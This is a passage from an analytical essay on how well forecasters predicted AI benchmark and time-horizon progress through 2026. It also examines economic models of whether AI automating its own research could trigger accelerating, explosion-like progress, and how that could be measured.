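SWE-bench Verified went the other way, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why. A likely reason is that the benchmark was faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most about 84 per cent. The forecasters had predicted 88. (Models have between them solved 87 per cent, presumably because some had seen the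 answers in training, which the audit also found.)

Respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three, but forecast only about half the revenue that the companies reached. Many thought revenue would double or triple in a year. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold, to about $31 billion. Respondents had only a short revenue trend to work from, and growth sped up.

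The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

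The conclusion is probably right, but five years of progress in a few weeks is weaker evidence for it than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 20 per cent of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about one time in six. The question also counts the best score by any model on any edition of the test, so chance can raise the answer but not lower it, which a careful forecaster should have allowed for.

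### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks eventually become too easy, which ends their usefulness as trends. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, devised a measure that should last longer. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models do better on short tasks than on long ones, roughly according to

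chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs and s describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter.

In March 2025 METR estimated that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. All three figures come from the same results, so a forecast depends heavily on how much of the past the forecaster thinks still applies.

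We can test this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes. A year later, depending on the doubling time, the best model should have reached:

seven months: 60 × 2^(12/7) minutes ≈ 3.3 hours

four months: 60 × 2^(12/4) minutes = 8 hours

89 days: 60 × 2^(365/89) minutes ≈ 17 hours

METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The long-run trend's prediction was therefore too low by a factor of nearly four, although it correctly predicted a large increase. Several groups have since settled on a doubling time of about four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reports that he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and that his colleague Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5.

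The Institute's panel faced the same choice in April 2026, when the best 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

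For the 8.4 months from the survey's start to the end of the year, the two trends give:

doubling every seven months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

doubling every four months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours

The experts' median matches the older, slower trend, though they may not have used that trend to reach it. A panel that had used the more recent trend would have expected nearly twice as much.

The panel also expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The median expert expected the 80 per cent horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, whereas a seven-month doubling time would get it there in autumn 2027. Superforecasters said 2028, so they are not always more cautious about AI than the experts.

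METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and would say only that the Mythos model's 50 per cent horizon was at least that long. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If it had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, passing three of them instead of two could shift the model's estimated horizon from below those tasks to above them. Writing longer tasks is expensive because somebody has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

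The shortage of hard tasks is a more serious problem than the assumptions in the curve-fitting. METR corrected one of those assumptions in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent time horizons by up to 20 per cent, or about five or six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. Without enough hard tasks, no one can tell whether the trend has continued, slowed or sped up since the spring.

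### A steady index and a sudden jump

Epoch AI tries to avoid the limits of any one test by combining many of them in its Capabilities Index. It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

where s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A new, harder benchmark can then continue the scale when models have mastered an old one.

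According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best model's capability has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year from GPT-5, the best model would reach 166 in September 2026. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, at 167.

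A forecaster who had continued the slower trend from GPT-4 would have expected about 153. That forecast would have been 14 points too low, which is a little less than two years of progress at the old rate. The error is meaningful but far smaller than Grace's largest historical jumps, which equaled a century or more of progress. The index sped up once and has since been easy to extrapolate.

Over the last six months of that period, scores on one test moved very differently. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle-like games that players must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published the following best scores in 2026. The odds column divides each score by what was left to gain.

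| Date | Model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The odds rose steadily, even though the scores seem to jump. The odds grew 86-fold in the four months to July, or about threefold a month, and then nearly fourfold in six weeks, which is also close to threefold a month. Epoch AI's formula predicts that if capability rises at a constant rate, the odds multiply by the same factor each month, so the score stays near zero, rises quickly through the middle and then levels off. Much of the suddenness comes from the scale, as it does when long answers are marked all-or-nothing.

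Three points are too few to prove this, and the rate depends on the starting date. Counting from Claude Opus 4.6's release in February gives slower growth over the first stretch, at just over twofold a month. Companies may also have started training models for this kind of puzzle after seeing the test, which would raise scores on it faster than the models' general ability. An index that averages many benchmarks would hardly change as a result.

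Scores also depend on how the Foundation runs the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model remembers during a game. The 37-point difference is larger than the whole gain since July.

The jump therefore seems to reflect the test more than a sudden change in general ability. But the models did go from solving almost none of the games to solving most of them, and somebody who needed that ability would have seen a sudden jump. In March, a forecaster had only one score, which was near zero. The formula requires an estimate of the monthly rate, which takes at least two scores, and by the time the second was available the best model had reached 30 per cent.

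### Forecasts that ran too fast

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts his prediction among four misses in five settled predictions. In the other three, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct prediction was of the olympiad gold medal.

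The website deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and five predictions are too few for a meaningful success rate. It also counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a complete failure. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of progress and judged company leaders much less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. In his assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd was not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he reports that his own figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

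*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a more useful case because it contains many dated predictions. The group later graded the predictions for 2025 and concluded that events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's AI that can replace human programmers would arrive about 35 months after publication, around March 2028, instead of 23 months after, in March 2027.

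The forecasters graded their own work, and a single figure for the pace can hide large differences between predictions. Still, 65 per cent is a respectable result for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. The same forecasters can also overestimate progress in one area and underestimate it in another. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for such a programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at coding faster than he expected in the previous few months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again by August. Much of the remaining disagreement about dates is over whether AI will speed up its own development.

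### When AI would match the forecasters

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver guessed that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* uses ForecastBench to test these predictions by giving AI models and people the same questions about future events.

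Cowen was much closer. By July 2026 the Institute's analysis suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Trend extrapolation had worked well here. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extended the lines on ForecastBench's charts had long expected the crossing in 2026 or 2027. Some expert judgement had been less successful. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that language models might not be the right tool for the job. He still thinks they were behind at the time, but now considers them close to the best people. (He works with a company that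 makes such systems.)

Sources disagree about what superforecasters themselves had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to a summary of an Institute survey that made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating the benchmark. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

Winning one tournament takes some luck, and parity on ForecastBench means only that the Institute could not detect a difference. The Metaculus Cup's questions also closed within months. AI systems have not yet shown that they can predict a sudden jump years ahead, and people have rarely done so either.

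## Forecasting self-accelerating AI research from a few estimates, 1965 to 2026

Forecasts of AI's progress over the next decade depend heavily on whether AI will speed up its own development. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that it would. He imagined a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'," Good wrote (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

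Good's argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would stay large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine surpasses its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly argue that even when AI does all the work, an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or research runs short of something AI can't supply.

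Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI with Fermi's pile as early as 2013. He had no measurable counterpart for k, the pile's multiplication factor, but economists have since proposed one.

### Returns to research effort

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Let r be the returns to research effort, the number of times S doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, for example, two doublings of effort bring three doublings of efficiency.

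Now suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of S also takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(−(1 − 1/r))

At r = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, twice as many researchers do it, and the time stays the same. Above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling comes sooner. Below 1, the work grows faster and progress slows. In terms of growth rates, S grows at a rate proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model gives:

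| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 15 months | 44 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 1.8 months | 15 months |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 22 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software to become infinitely efficient. Something the model leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

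### A year of progress in five weeks

In September 2026, 22 researchers put numbers into a model of this kind. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. All wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, took their estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Its central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three subfields it covers: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models.

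The group's version of the model splits r into two parts, so that r = λ ÷ β. The first, λ, describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. The second, β, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. S then grows at a rate proportional to S^(λ − β). Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4 and λ − β equal to 0.39. The calculation runs:

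each doubling takes 2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76 times as long as the last

progress becomes ten times faster after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings

nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The 4.5 months is an estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. After about a year and a half, then, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that economists usually expect progress to double at most, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r at 1.4 gives the simpler model in the table above and lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The conclusion therefore depends much more on r than on λ.

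In another respect the calculation is cautious. It starts from today's pace, although full automation would presumably bring an immediate jump in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce too. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI models used about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks lasting up to eight hours:

10¹³ ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researcher-days of work per day

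Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading companies now employ only thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be an enormous increase. But they assume that AI systems are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, and they acknowledge that many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

### How uncertain r is

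Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals for the three estimates of r are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values both below and above 1. In the simple model, the lowest value, 0.38, makes each doubling take about three times as long as the last, and the highest, 3.21, makes it take 0.62 times as long.

This uncertainty is worse for a forecaster than the fifty-fold range in 1941 estimates of the critical mass, because a bomb was feasible anywhere in that range, while the range for r leaves open whether progress would speed up at all.

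Some of the uncertainty comes from how researchers measure effort. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas were useful. If efficiency doubles three times while the subfield's cumulative effort doubles twice, r is 1.5, but it drops to 0.75 if the relevant effort, including that of the neighbouring fields, doubled four times.

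The history behind the estimates also comes from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some improvements are much more useful at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal when developers train with plenty of computing power and rather little when they don't. Researchers may therefore have credited software with gains that depended on more chips, which would make r too high for a world where the supply of chips is fixed. (Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading. Developers may have looked for methods that suit large scale *because* they expected to have more chips, and might find other methods if they did not.)

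Some errors would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training and omit later improvements, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running models.

### Where r stops resembling k

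Both r and k have a threshold at 1, but it marks a different change for each. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, while software keeps improving even with r below 1, though more and more slowly. If k is constant and above 1, fissions double at regular intervals. Software efficiency would do the same at r = 1, and with r above 1 each doubling would take less time than the last.

A small difference in r also matters less than a small difference in k. After 20 doublings, the next one takes about twice as long as the first if r = 0.95, and about half as long if r = 1.05. That gap is large, but it takes a million-fold improvement in software efficiency to produce it. A chain reaction in a pile can run through thousands of generations within seconds, so even a tiny excess of k over 1 matters.

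Fermi's team could also treat the materials in the pile as fixed, but r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues accept, because software can't become more efficient forever. The five-week figure requires S to grow about 360-fold while r stays near 1.4, and nobody knows whether that much improvement remains. The model is also being applied far outside the range of its evidence. It assumes a workforce that grows from thousands to millions, while economists have tested such equations mostly on research that was growing by a few per cent a year.

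### Limits from computing power

AI systems that do research need computing power for their experiments as well as to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs. If chips are scarce, a laboratory with a million AI researchers may just have a longer queue of untested ideas.

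Economists describe this with a formula in which research labour and computing power can partly replace each other. Setting both to 1 today and giving them equal weight,

pace of progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither labour nor computing power can fully replace the other. As labour grows without limit, the first term approaches zero, so with computing power fixed at today's level, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2, which gives a limit of about 30 times today's pace. The limit is 4 times at ρ = −0.5 and about 1,000 times at ρ = −0.1. The tenfold acceleration in the five-week calculation is therefore possible at ρ = −0.2 or −0.1 but not at −0.5. Epoch AI, in a passage the essay quotes, says nobody has estimated ρ well.

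Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The result depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small experiments are informative enough, more efficient software lets a laboratory run more of them on the same chips, and the shortage of computing power eases. If experiments must be nearly as large as the latest model, they grow as the models do, so a laboratory that can run 100 of them before its software improves can still run only 100 afterwards. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion would be impossible in that case.

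Experiments also take time. Ord uses "generation time", a term from the physics of chain reactions, for the time needed to get from one AI system to a better successor. He shows that if this time has a minimum, no amount of improvement per cycle can produce the infinite growth in the simple model. His result rules out only that most extreme case, because growth could still be faster than exponential, and therefore dangerous.

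Large training runs can take three months or more. In the five-week calculation, software efficiency is doubling about every two weeks by the end, so laboratories could not wait for a new large model before using each doubling. They would need improvements they can add to existing models, or much shorter training runs. More efficient training might shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

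### What companies report

Chan and colleagues report that the share of research Anthropic's systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an independent check would be valuable. OpenAI reports that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of Chan and colleagues' paper. But OpenAI's newest model still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

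Automating a large share of AI research does not necessarily speed it up much. Suppose a project consists of fixed tasks that people do one after another, and AI completes 26 per cent of the work instantly. The other 74 per cent takes as long as before, so the project finishes 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI completes 90 per cent, the project finishes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times as fast. Real laboratories can rearrange their work and try things nobody had time for, so these figures are not strict limits, but they suggest that automating the last few tasks could speed up research more than automating the first quarter.

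The public record shows no corresponding acceleration so far. In September 2026 the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was still rising at roughly the same rate as it had since 2024. This is some evidence against a strong feedback loop over the summer, though much of the design of models released in September came from research done before the share reached 26 per cent.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

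Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's present contribution is enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiplied three quantities:

return to research × gain in research per index point × index points per unit of software progress

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. They set the return to research, their counterpart of r, at 1 because software efficiency and research resources had both grown about threefold a year. The last quantity is about 6.5, based on how index scores rise with computing power. For acceleration to sustain itself, an extra index point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

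They compared this with Anthropic's recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent a point, which is well short of 15. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

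They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present but getting stronger. That seems a fair reading of their numbers, though the numbers support it only narrowly. The 9 per cent gain per point is an average, and early models may have contributed very little. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each point added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold could also be wrong. In one estimate the paper cites, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are now increasing their research effort that fast without getting faster progress, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. In a note for METR (2026),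 two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Acceleration might also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of running a model, and AI researchers are good at improving only one. Making that process almost free nearly halves the total cost, but progress then stalls until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI makes faster progress where it can check its own results quickly. It might therefore become much better at optimising code without improving much at tasks that are harder to check.

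Experts haven't settled the matter. In an August 2025 study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective computing power (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple in speed by 2029. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI could build a successor without progress accelerating. Even the September paper calls an explosion far from certain, as Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

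### A subcritical pile for AI research

To do for AI what Fermi's team did with small piles, researchers would need a quantity they can measure while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes one that is closer to k than r is:

R = gain in research productivity × share that survives ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement in AI makes research 10 per cent more productive, but half of this gain is lost because ideas fail in testing or never reach the next model. The improvement also uses up some easy ideas, which makes further progress 8 per cent harder. R is then 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.6, and the effect shrinks over successive models. If more than 80 per cent of the gain were kept, R would exceed 1 and the effect would grow.

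In Burtsev's model, spending more money speeds up progress without changing R, so a forecaster can't infer R from how fast AI is improving. Similarly, a physicist can't infer k from the number of neutrons in a pile without knowing the strength of the source. R can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and can fall below 1 again as ideas become harder to find. Several companies can also pass 1 together when none has done so alone. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, their combined R is 1.1.

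Burtsev's equations imply that when R is below 1, feedback multiplies a steady outside contribution by 1 ÷ (1 − R), as with a neutron source in a subcritical reactor. A laboratory could look for the threshold by holding its staff and computing power fixed, supplying a known stream of improvements from outside, and measuring the total extra progress over several generations of AI. If the total was twice the outside contribution, R would be 0.5, and if it was five times, R would be 0.8. Plotting the inverse of this ratio for successive models would show whether it was falling toward zero, which corresponds to R = 1.

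METR has tested one part of this loop. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the training software and up to $10,000 each to improve it. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The small model does none of the research, so the experiment tests how well AI improves software, not whether the improved software produces better AI researchers.

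A single round could also be misleading. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes the common complaint that such agents only reach the low-hanging fruit. Good results in the first round may therefore reveal little about the next, so a laboratory would need to measure several rounds.

Other measurements would fill in the missing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to show how well one can replace the other. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people, and the cheapest would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model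 adds to researchers' productivity, which would replace the engineers' own impressions.

Even with these measurements, forecasters would have a harder task than Fermi did. His small piles were a good guide to the large one, but results from a small AI model may not hold for a bigger one. A full cycle of AI development takes months, during which companies change their chips, data and staff, so a laboratory might get only a few noisy readings before the threshold.

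People outside the companies would have even less evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that there is almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.
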